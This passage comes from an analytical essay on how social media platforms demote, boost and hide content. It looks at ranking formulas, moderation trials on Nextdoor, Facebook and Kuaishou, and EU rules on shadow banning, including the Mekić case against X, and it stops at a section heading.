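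The two figures are compatible because one measures views and the other measures videos. If both described the same feed, a heated video would average 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an ordinary one. Heating would be a powerful safety tool if used for a first-aid lesson, and unlike a multiplier, it does not depend on predictions of what each viewer will enjoy. It also gives an individual employee a great deal of influence that viewers cannot see.

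A platform can instead build the preference into its ranking by raising whole classes of sources, such as health authorities or established news organisations. Engagement ranking does not favour such sources on its own. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026) found that on Twitter, before it became X, accounts verified under the old system, such as businesses and government officials, got less exposure in the algorithmic feed than unverified accounts or those that had paid for verification. Raising official sources therefore means overriding the engagement ranking, and somebody has to decide who counts as an authority.

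The choice of what to raise can also depend on the viewer. RankAid, a method from Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, is meant for people who may be suicidal. It takes the recommender's prediction and adjusts it:

New score = max(0, prediction − α × *v* × *ρ* + β × *v* × *τ*)

Here *v* is the viewer's vulnerability, *ρ* is the item's risk and *τ* is its capacity to calm or comfort, all between 0 and 1. The weights α and β set the strength of the penalty and the boost. If the viewer is not vulnerable, *v* is zero and the ranking does not change.

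Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues gave risk and comfort a weight of 0.2 each. They assigned the thriller *Copycat* a risk of 0.70 and a comfort value of 0.30, and *Toy Story* a risk of 0.05 and a comfort value of 0.85. Suppose the recommender predicts 0.80 for *Copycat* and 0.60 for *Toy Story*. For a viewer in the deepest crisis, *Copycat* falls to 0.72 and *Toy Story* rises to 0.76, so *Toy Story* ranks first. For a viewer half as vulnerable, the scores are 0.76 and 0.68, and *Copycat* stays ahead.

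The test of RankAid was a simulation that used MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, and involved no patients. A language model read the plot summaries of 3,882 films and supplied the risk and comfort values, while the researchers raised *v* from 0 to 1 for every user. Harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations at the start and none once *v* reached 0.56. The share of therapeutic films rose from 53.2% to 97.0% when *v* reached 1. The score for how well the list matched each person's actual ratings fell from 0.220 to 0.150, a loss of almost a third, which the researchers regard as acceptable.

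The result is partly built in, because the same language model produced both the values that drove the ranking and the labels used to measure its success. The catalogue also favoured the method, since nearly half the films counted as therapeutic and the system usually had a close substitute to offer. A person in crisis whose feed is mostly despairing videos may have the thin feed described above. RankAid also needs some other system to have already assessed how vulnerable the viewer is, and that assessment is the hardest and most intrusive part of the problem.

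A platform can also leave individual items alone and change what the ranking rewards. X seems to be doing this for posts that fish for replies. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post with the reply label, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch was on. X has also written, but not turned on, a 70% cut for strangers' posts with unusually many reposts per like, which it calls "negativity".

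A more ambitious alternative is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter data in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the top posts from about 800 users' engagement-ranked feeds and the newest posts from accounts those users followed, then asked the users about both. Among the political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political posts.

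When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' stated preferences, the feeds became less angry and hostile. They also tilted towards the user's own political side, because people tend to say they want posts they agree with. The researchers reduced that tilt by breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts, but a platform that adopts stated preferences is still choosing which of its users' wishes to serve.

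### Amplified compared with what

Milli and colleagues describe the angry posts as amplified relative to a chronological feed of followed accounts. That baseline is reasonable, since Twitter offered such a feed as an option, but it is not neutral. It favors people who post often, and because it contains no posts from strangers, any recommendation from outside a user's network counts as amplification. The comparison hardly makes sense on TikTok, where strangers' videos fill the main feed.

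Accurate figures can show the same post as amplified or suppressed, depending on which viewers are counted and what the post is compared with. Suppose someone has 10,000 followers, of whom 2,000 would see a post in a chronological feed. The ranked feed shows it to 3,000 people, made up of 600 followers and 2,400 strangers. Compared with the chronological feed, the platform has amplified the post by half. The author may count only followers and see a 70% cut. If similar posts from accounts of that size usually reach 5,000 people, a researcher who compares accounts will conclude that the platform suppressed it.

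The dispute affects how to judge a demotion. If engagement ranking gives the street fight three times the audience it would have had in a chronological feed, and a demotion then halves that audience, the fight still reaches one and a half times as many people as it would have in the chronological feed. The platform has suppressed the video compared with its engagement ranking but amplified it compared with a chronological feed, so either claim is useful only if the baseline is given.

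I think the chronological feed is the better baseline for judging a whole ranking system, because it approximates what users would see if the platform stopped choosing posts for them. To judge a single safety measure, it is better to compare the same ranking system with and without that measure.

### When the state decides

Governments also set rules for what platforms show. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued provisions on algorithmic recommendation that took effect in March 2022. Their suppression rules require platforms to stop the spread of illegal content as soon as they find it, and forbid them to use illegal or harmful keywords as interests for targeting users.

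The same provisions require platforms to boost content that reflects "mainstream values" by showing it in their most prominent places, including the first screen, trending searches and pop-up windows. Platforms must also give staff a way to intervene manually. Another article forbids platforms from manipulating trending lists to influence public opinion. Read together, the two articles reserve that influence for officially approved content. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations.

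A notice reported in December 2026 goes further for micro-dramas, serials made of very short episodes for the phone. It would allow platforms to recommend only dramas in the top two tiers. Platforms can ordinarily recommend anything they have no reason to exclude, but under a rule like this a drama would have to reach one of those tiers first, so new or cheap productions would be suppressed by default.

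Platforms also limit posts in particular countries because of elections and local laws. X's code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, with different treatment for accounts the viewer follows. The developers quoted the statute in a comment above the filter. Meta restricted more than 27 million items on Facebook and Instagram under local law in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first half, mostly because it made fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* that X began in September 2026 to show users when a legal demand had limited their posts and in which country.

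### Who pays for reduced reach

Suppressing a video harms the person who made it, whoever orders the suppression. Creators who earn a living from their audience lose income when the platform demotes them, even by mistake, and they may not find out for weeks.

*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) cites earlier research which found that engagement with downranked posts fell, but people went on posting them. This contradicts the usual defence of demotion, that the penalty teaches people to make something else. If the finding holds generally, demotion penalises creators without changing what they produce, and the second half of the 2018 case for it fails.

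Lee and Sundaram propose that users bid for places in their followers' feeds. Each user says how much a post matters to them, and software bids on their behalf within a budget. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction fills the places, and each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because of that win. If the bids for one place are 5, 3 and 2, the highest bidder wins and pays 3. The price depends on the other bids, so users gain nothing by exaggerating or understating how much a post matters to them.

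The platform taxes anyone who posts toxic or misleading content, so they have a smaller budget and win fewer places. The platform does not remove the content. Creators can then choose which posts to spend their remaining money on, which demotion does not let them do.

In simulations, the auctions gave creators 36.3% more value than other feed designs on a network taken from real data, and 31.4% more on three artificial networks. They also spread attention more evenly, although of the two versions Lee and Sundaram tried, the one that gave creators more value usually spread it less evenly. The gain in value is expected, because they measured creators' welfare by adding up the value that creators placed on the posts people saw, which is the sum the auctions are designed to maximise.

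The proposal answers the complaint that creators have no say, but it does less about mistakes. The tax relies on a quality score that Lee and Sundaram assume some existing classifier can supply, so a creator whom the classifier misjudges is still penalized, through a smaller budget instead of a lower rank. Their auction also covers only followers' feeds, whereas exclusion from recommendation harms creators by keeping their posts out of non-followers' feeds.

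## Testing whether an intervention reduces harm

Platforms usually check whether demoting or excluding videos helps anyone by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version of a system and compares the outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the change. The test can only show effects on the outcomes the platform compares.

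### Four outcomes that move separately

Tests of content controls mostly measure one or more of these:

- Exposure is how many times, or for how long, people see harmful content.
- User reports show how often people flag what they see.
- Later posting is what users go on to write or upload, including the users whose posts the platform acted on.
- Time spent covers how often people visit and how long they stay.

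Any of these can improve while the others stay the same. Suppose 100,000 people see the street fight from the earlier example and one in 2,000 reports it, which makes 50 reports. The platform then learns who dislikes fights and shows the video to 100,000 people who enjoy them, of whom one in 10,000 reports it. Reports fall by 80%, to 10, but exposure is unchanged and time spent has probably gone up.

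Harm is what happens to people, such as distress, imitation or a threat carried out. Server logs don't record it, so to measure it, researchers have to ask people about it.

### Two trials on Nextdoor

Platforms have published very few trials of hiding borderline content. Nextdoor, a network that neighbours join under their real names and addresses, is an exception. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials there, each with 100,000 users split evenly between a filtered and an unfiltered version.

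The 2022 trial covered comments seen by members in the United States. Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%.

Late reports explain much of that weakness. Somebody has to read a comment before anyone can report it, and everyone who reads it before the filter acts still counts as exposed. Nextdoor would get a 12% cut if 88 of every 100 views came before the filter acted. The slowest 2% of filtered comments had been up for a week or more before Nextdoor hid them. Another cause is probably that the trial counted a comment as offensive once a member had reported it, but Nextdoor hid it only if the model also gave it a high score. People kept seeing reported comments with low scores.

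In the trial that began in November 2023, Nextdoor checked English-language posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them, rather than waiting for reports as it had before. It used Perspective, a free Google tool that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. For the filtered group, it hid anything that scored 0.70 or more from newsfeeds and held back notifications about such posts. Grüning and Katsaros compared the 60 days before each member joined the trial with the 60 days after.

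| Average per member | Unfiltered, before | Unfiltered, after | Filtered, before | Filtered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts seen | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.004 |
| Offensive comments seen | 0.227 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.071 |
| All posts seen | 148.8 | 148.4 | 143.0 | 142.7 |
| Visits | 12.0 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Comments written | 0.462 | 0.467 | 0.358 | 0.354 |
| Offensive comments written | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

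After the change, the filtered group saw 95% fewer offensive posts and 70% fewer offensive comments than the unfiltered group. Neither trial showed a detectable change in how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted, whether offensive or not. The only other change was in the later trial, where the comments people saw were slightly less toxic on average.

Nextdoor hid posts that Perspective scored at 0.70 or more, and the trial then used the same tool to count how many offensive posts people saw. The 95% reduction is therefore mostly evidence that the filter was running. If Perspective recognised only 60% of the posts that members would find offensive, the true reduction would be about 57%.

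Grüning and Katsaros argue that the later trial rules out a weak filter as the reason nothing else changed, but this is uncertain because Nextdoor had so little offensive content to remove. The unfiltered group saw about one offensive post in every 1,750. If the published averages are totals for each trial's full length, as the figure of 12 visits per member suggests, the later filter prevented about 0.25 offensive views per member in 60 days, and the 2022 filter prevented about 0.28 in 30 days. The two trials defined "offensive" differently, so the comparison is rough, but the later filter may have changed people's feeds no more than the 2022 filter did, even though it was far stronger in percentage terms.

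The trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In the later trial, that is about 0.9 visits on an average of 12, or 7%. For offensive comments written, it is about 0.001 on an average of 0.002, or roughly half, so the trial would probably have missed the effect if filtering had cut offensive commenting by a quarter.

Both trials also randomised people as viewers. A post that scored 0.80 lost readers in the filtered group whichever group its author was in, so the author lost the same share of their audience either way. The comparison therefore tests whether people write differently when they see less offensive material, but not whether they write differently when fewer people see their posts. Facebook's 2018 plan to reduce the audience for borderline posts was meant to have that second effect.

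### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied the people who write comments, using 412 million public comments that adults in the United States posted in English on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment, warned the commenter, and suspended recent offenders for a day.

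A randomised trial would have meant leaving violent threats up for a control group. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead compared comments that scored just above a threshold with comments that scored just below it. Such comments are nearly alike, so any jump in what their authors do next comes from Facebook's action. The method has to allow for exceptions, because Facebook deletes some lower-scoring comments after user reports and spares some higher-scoring ones. It therefore divides two jumps:

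Effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour ÷ jump in the chance of deletion

If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per person, the effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

For people with no recent violations, deletion led to 0.117 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the next seven days, a reduction of about half from the average of 0.23 among people just below the deletion threshold. The effect lasted, with 0.192 fewer such comments over 28 days. Deletion also initially reduced commenting by 4.6 comments a week, from a usual 13, but that effect was no longer detectable after three weeks.

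Deletion also reduced violations by other people. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments when Facebook acted, deletion led to 0.95 fewer later violations, where comparable threads averaged 1.5. Excluding the original author, the reduction was 0.88.

Hiding had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. For first offenders over seven days, the estimate was 0.007 more violations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 fewer to 0.026 more. If hiding deterred anyone at that threshold, its effect was at most about a tenth as strong as that of deletion. This null result is far more informative than Nextdoor's because the interval is so narrow.

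Grüning and Katsaros think the notice explains the difference, since people can't learn from having a comment hidden if Facebook doesn't tell them. That is plausible, but Facebook always warned people when it deleted their comments, so the data don't show whether the warning or the deletion caused the effect. Other people in the thread got no warning and still broke fewer rules, which suggests that removing the comment had some effect of its own. The comments also differed, with those near the hiding threshold scoring lower than those near the deletion threshold.

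The outcome measure also has a weakness, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted a later violation only when Facebook acted on the comment. A person who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would appear to have stopped making them.

### What Kuaishou's fall in reports means

Kuaishou tested KuaiMod, its video moderation model, on two parts of its service. Nebula is a lightweight version of the app devoted to short videos, and Featured shows videos of relatively high quality. Each has more than 10 million daily users. The model judged videos that users had already reported more than five times, and Kuaishou stopped promoting those it found to be violations. Lu and colleagues give these results:

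| Change against the control group | Nebula | Featured |
|---|---|---|
| Report rate | −24.34% | −18.98% |
| Daily users | +0.016% | −0.002% |
| Total time in the app | −0.002% | +0.012% |

Lu and colleagues do not say how many users took part, how long the tests ran or whether the differences were statistically significant. The drop in reports is probably too large to be due to chance on a service of this size. The changes in use could easily be noise, and Kuaishou's claim that moderation helps the business is based on changes of this size. In another test, on its main app, Kuaishou used KuaiMod's judgments in personalised recommendation. Daily users rose by 0.028% and total time by 0.063%, but Lu and colleagues do not give a report rate for this test.

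User reports determined which videos KuaiMod reviewed. They were also the measure of its success, both in the test and in its daily updates, which treat a lower report rate as a better policy. The test therefore cannot show whether KuaiMod missed violations that people enjoy and do not report. Like Nextdoor's 2022 filter, KuaiMod also acted with a delay, because a video had to collect six reports before the model judged it. The test doesn't show how much of the total exposure came before that.

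The number of reports also depends on things other than harm. A platform can halve it by moving the report button into a submenu, or raise it by showing people that it acts on reports. On Nextdoor, people in the filtered group saw 95% fewer offensive posts but did not detectably change how often they reported what they saw, though reports were too rare there for the comparison to be very informative. Kuaishou's result is good evidence that viewers saw fewer videos they wanted to complain about, but it does not show that they were harmed less.

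### Experiments that ask people how they feel

Researchers without access to a platform can still run trials by recruiting volunteers to install a browser extension that changes the feed on their screens. This lets the researchers survey participants, but the extension works only on desktop computers.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran such a test on X during the 2024 US election campaign and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. These posts made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds,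 so there was far more to remove than on Nextdoor.

The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days, then spent seven days with either an ordinary feed or an altered one. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure to them by 23%.

People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, people with reduced exposure also rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody knows whether the change in political feeling lasted.

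Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. People with reduced exposure reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw, more than a third less than the 0.74% in the control group, but the trial was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. A platform could not safely conclude from this that the change would not reduce engagement.

In an earlier and longer experiment, hiding toxic posts did have a downside. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements. After two weeks of ordinary use, their extension spent six weeks hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them. The threshold was low enough to catch text that about three in ten people would call toxic. The extension hid 6.6% of the content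 the platforms served and reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

Users with the extension spent 1.3 minutes (9.2%) less per day on Facebook and 0.6 minutes less on YouTube. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook. But they spent 1.8 minutes more per day on 38 other sites, including Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that measured exposure only on its own service would record a fall but miss what its users saw elsewhere.

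The posts and comments that participants wrote also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though nobody had warned or punished them. This seems to differ from the Nextdoor results, but the extension hid about one item in 15, a much larger share than in the Nextdoor trials. The study also measured the average toxicity of everything people wrote, which can change even when hardly anyone writes anything extreme. Together, the results suggest that people pick up the tone of their feeds, but that hiding one post in 1,750 is too little to show it.

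*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also tested boosting. From September 2024 to February 2025, the trial randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. Boosting constructive posts alone had no detectable effect on polarisation, but boosting them and demoting toxic posts did. The trial could not distinguish the effects of those two rankings from each other, so the results only hint that boosting needs to be combined with demotion. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Users also rated their experience slightly worse.

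Hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health in a newer trial. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations among people for whom an extension hid toxic posts. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and loneliness also rose. A comparison group, for whom the extension hid the same amount of content at random, showed no such effect, so a shorter or disrupted feed was not the cause.

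The researchers' explanation is that rude posts often come from people the user knows or sides with, so hiding them cuts the user off from a conversation. The effect was large for people who mainly used Facebook or Twitter and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers gather around topics. This was a fairly small trial, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger one, though most of their rankings did not target toxic posts. The finding also covers only everyday rudeness, not filmed killings. But it means a platform cannot assume that people are better off seeing less of the content it classes as harmful.

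### A test plan

Suppose a platform wants to know whether to halve the ranking scores of borderline violent videos such as the street fight. It must first decide whose behaviour to study, because that determines what to randomise.

| Question | Randomise | What this design misses |
|---|---|---|
| Do viewers see less violence, feel better or leave? | Viewers | How posters react, because posters in both groups lose the same share of viewers |
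| Do posters change what they upload? | Posters | The effect on viewers, whose feeds mix videos from both groups |
| Do whole conversations or communities change? | Threads, neighbourhoods or regions | Small effects, because there are fewer independent units |

Randomising communities requires a larger sample than randomising individuals because people in the same place behave alike. For groups of *m* people whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of people divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ. With 1,000 neighbourhoods of 100 people and a correlation of 0.02, the divisor is about 3, so the 100,000 people provide about as much information as 34,000 people randomised individually.

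The viewer trial should have three groups. One sees the ordinary feed, one sees a feed with violent videos demoted, and one sees a feed with the same number of videos demoted at random. Comparing the last two groups would show whether an effect comes from demoting violent videos or from changing the ranking at all. The poster trial should also have three groups. The platform ranks the first group's videos as usual, demotes the second group's borderline videos without telling them, and demotes the third group's borderline videos and notifies them. This would separate the effect of the notice from the effect of losing viewers, which the Facebook data could not do.

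In an experiment, no group should keep seeing material that the platform would otherwise remove, such as a filmed killing. For such material, the platform can instead compare cases on either side of its threshold for intervening, a method Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used.

#### Outcomes

The main outcome of the viewer trial should be the share of views that go to violent videos. People who do not know which group a view came from should judge a random sample of all views, including views of videos the classifier passed. If violent videos take 0.5% of views in the ordinary feed, the platform needs to judge about 9,600 views per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.25%. Judging both groups would cost about $12,500 at 65 cents a video, the cost of professional reviewers in the comparison described earlier. For livestreams, where TikTok has also run an A/B test, the measure should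 be viewer-minutes.

The secondary outcomes should include user reports, time spent on the platform, time on other services if users agree to share it, and a short survey on distress and loneliness. To detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations, about 1,600 people per group need to complete the survey, well over twice as many as the mental-health trial had in total. The platform should decide in advance how much worse the survey results can get before it stops its own trial.

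#### Duration

The trial should record two weeks of ordinary use and then run for at least three months. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. Shorter trials can mislead because they capture users' first reaction. On Facebook, a one-week study would have found that deletion makes people comment much less, and only the longer follow-up showed that they returned and continued to break fewer rules. Creators may take even longer to change what they make, so the poster trial should run longer than the viewer trial if possible.

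#### Reading a null result

Before starting, the platform should write down the smallest effect that would change its decision. The sample it needs follows from that:

People per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ (smallest effect)²

On Nextdoor's figures, a trial would need about 300,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in offensive comments written, at the usual 5% significance level. That is six times as many as Nextdoor's trial had. The trial could be smaller if it enrolled only people who have written offensive comments before, since they write more of them on average, but the result would then apply only to them.

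The platform should judge the results by their confidence intervals, not by whether they are statistically significant. Suppose a 10% fall in violent uploads is the smallest that matters. An interval from a 3% fall to a 2% rise shows that the demotion has no useful effect on posters. An interval from a 30% fall to a 25% rise is also statistically insignificant, but it shows only that the trial was too small. In the viewer trial, the platform should first check the main outcome, the share of views going to violent videos. If that share hardly changed, as with Nextdoor's report-triggered filter, a lack of change in surveys or visits shows that this demotion was weak, not that seeing less violence makes no difference.

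## Telling users about suppression and correcting mistakes

Platforms often suppress posts without telling the people who wrote them, which is called shadow banning. In an interview published by Leiden University (2025), Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD student who took X to court over the practice, explained that a shadow-banned user still sees other people's posts, but they see that user's posts less often or not at all.

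### Why platforms keep quiet

Hiding posts without telling the people who wrote them is older than recommendation feeds. In 2006 Michael Pryor of Fog Creek Software described how the company's forum software hid a nuisance poster's messages from everyone except the poster. Nobody replied, so the person got bored and left. A spammer who came back to check would find the message still there and have no reason to try again.

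Platforms can make the same argument today. Rule-breakers who get a notice learn that the platform has caught them, so they can change the wording or open a new account. If they do this often enough, they learn roughly where the threshold lies.

Notices also create work for platforms because they can lead to appeals. In the last three months of 2023, TikTok removed 12.8 million items in the EU for breaking its guidelines. It restricted another 60.7 million, for example by keeping videos out of the For You feed or showing them only to adults. Uploaders and advertisers filed about 1.6 million appeals, roughly one for every eight removals. If people with restricted items had appealed at the same rate, TikTok would have received another 7.5 million appeals. At 65 cents each, the price of professional review in the comparison described earlier, reviewing them would cost nearly $5 million a quarter.

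But not telling users about suppression protects detection less than it seems to, because a spammer can look for the post from a second account. An ordinary creator whose views drop is much less likely to run that test, and may blame the video, the time of day or the algorithm.

Mistakes also do more harm when the platform doesn't tell creators that it has suppressed their videos. The 33% threshold for excluding the street fight from recommendation is based on the assumption that a wrongful exclusion does little harm, because the platform can lift it within minutes. If the creator never finds out, nobody asks the platform to lift it. Suppose a mistake that lasts for the life of the video does 4 units of harm instead of 1. The threshold then rises to 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, so a platform that doesn't tell creators about suppression should suppress less.

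Silently hiding content also doesn't seem to teach its author anything. In the Facebook comment study, only deletion, which came with a warning, reduced later violations.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act treats demotion as a restriction that a platform has to explain. These are its main provisions on the subject:

| Article | What it requires | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
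| 17 | A statement of reasons when the service removes, demotes or otherwise restricts content, stops payments or suspends an account | All hosting services |
| 20 | A free internal complaint system, open for at least six months after the decision | Online platforms, except small ones |
| 21 | Access to an independent settlement body, whose decisions are not binding | Online platforms, except small ones |
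| 27 | Terms that set out the main parameters of the recommendation system and any options for changing them | Online platforms, except small ones |
| 38 | At least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling | Platforms with 45 million or more monthly EU users |

The statement of reasons must reach the user no later than the date the restriction begins. It must give the type of restriction and, if relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts. It must also give the facts behind the decision, say whether the platform used automated means, name the law or rule at issue and explain how to seek redress. In a complaint against TikTok, the German civil liberties group GFF argues that the platform must say which aspect of the content it objects to, and that a general reference to the terms of service is not enough.

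Article 17 has an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, or spam. Lawmakers thus accepted the old argument for not telling users about suppression in the case where it is strongest. A platform also does not have to send a statement to someone whose contact details it does not have.

A larger gap comes from the definition of a restriction. The duty to explain applies when a platform acts because content is illegal or breaks its terms. X must therefore give the poster an explanation if it halves the street fight's score under a published rule on violence. But if the fight ranks low because the model predicts that a particular viewer will dislike it, X appears to have to give only the general description of its ranking required by Article 27, even though the poster sees the same fall in views. Meta's switch from demoting borderline content to personalised ranking may therefore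 have reduced how much it has to explain to users, whatever the company's reasons.

Under Article 27, a platform must name the most important criteria in its ranking and explain why they matter as much as they do. Creators can learn from this how the feed works in general, but not why a particular video failed.

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. X reported 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but none of them appeared in the database. TikTok reported 259 million and filed 169 million, with a median delay of 17.6 days. When a record is missing, outsiders cannot check whether the user was notified, though the user may still have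 received notice.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

### The case against X

On 11 October 2023, Mekić posted a link to a news article and criticised the European Commission over its campaign for a proposed law against online child sexual abuse. X then hid his account from search suggestions without telling him. On 24 October he filed a claim in Amsterdam under the EU's small claims procedure.

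X first explained the restriction three weeks later, saying that its automated systems had restricted the account over posts associated with child sexual exploitation. On 12 January 2024, 93 days after the post, X told him which post had triggered the restriction and said that it had lifted the restriction after a review. Mekić had been criticising a policy on child abuse, and the system had apparently flagged his post because of its subject.

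X argued that its terms allowed it to change users' access to features at any time, but the court refused to apply those clauses because they were unfair to consumers. On 5 July 2024 the court ruled that X had broken Article 17 by hiding Mekić's account without telling him and Article 12 by failing to provide a proper point of contact (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). X had also breached EU data protection law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X should have told Mekić that it had restricted his account, why it had done so and how he could contest it. Leerssen (2024) believed this was the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the Act (*The DSA's first shadow banning case*).

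Meta had lost a similar case a month earlier. A Belgian court of appeal ordered it to pay €27,779 over a shadow ban to Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament for the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, according to The European Conservative, an outlet sympathetic to his politics. Meta has always denied using shadow bans.

In a second Dutch case, an appeals court in March 2026 upheld a ruling that Meta must let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands view posts chronologically (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why. A chronological feed also gives suppressed authors some protection, because lowering a post's ranking score doesn't change its place in the feed.

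### What TikTok's 97.6% measures

Very few people sue, so most corrections depend on the platforms' own systems. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in late 2025 were "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today. Probably no one checked all 105 million automated removals, so what the figure means depends on what TikTok counts as confirmation.

TikTok's earlier reports defined accuracy in two different ways. For September 2023, TikTok used the share of appealed videos and ads that it did not reinstate, and reported an error rate of about 6%. For the following quarter, it counted all automated decisions, including restrictions as well as removals, and treated each one as accurate unless it was overturned. The reported error rate fell to 1.4%, but the change in method could explain the whole drop.

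Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the Act requires platforms to report accuracy but does not define it. A platform can estimate its true error rate by having people re-review a random sample of decisions. It can also count successful complaints, but this gives only a minimum error rate, because many people with a good case never complain. A platform that counts complaints can even improve its reported accuracy by granting fewer of them.

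TikTok's public wording doesn't make clear whether the 97.6% comes from a random sample or from complaints. If it comes from a random sample, the earlier estimate of 2.5 million wrong decisions in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day, stands. If it comes from complaints, and only one wronged user in four complained and won, the true number would be about 10 million.

The trend is just as hard to determine. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy on 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025, which implies about 220,000 mistakes if the rate applies to all of them. But Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the later total included comments for the first time, so the two periods are not comparable.

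Reinstatements provide a separate check on how often platforms remove content by mistake. According to ITWeb, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million, or 4.8%. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of reinstatements is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, provided the reinstated items come from the same group of removals and the platform restored them because it had been wrong. Even if a third of TikTok's reinstatements happened for some other reason, at least 3.2% of removals would have been mistakes. This is compatible with the 2.4% error rate in the EU, which covers only automated decisions and includes comments, but it suggests that the rate for videos alone is higher.

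The same report template asks for recall, and Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' answers:

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Facebook | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 86.4% | 0.15% |

These platforms are almost certainly not measuring the same thing. TikTok's recall is identical to the share of its removals that were automated, which suggests it calculated that share and ignored violations that both its systems and its staff missed. YouTube's figure, taken literally, would mean that its systems miss nearly all violations.

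Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Neither figure shows how often platforms are wrong overall, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. But appeals do correct a great many mistakes, and shadow-banned users have no way to appeal.

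### Who gets wrongly suppressed

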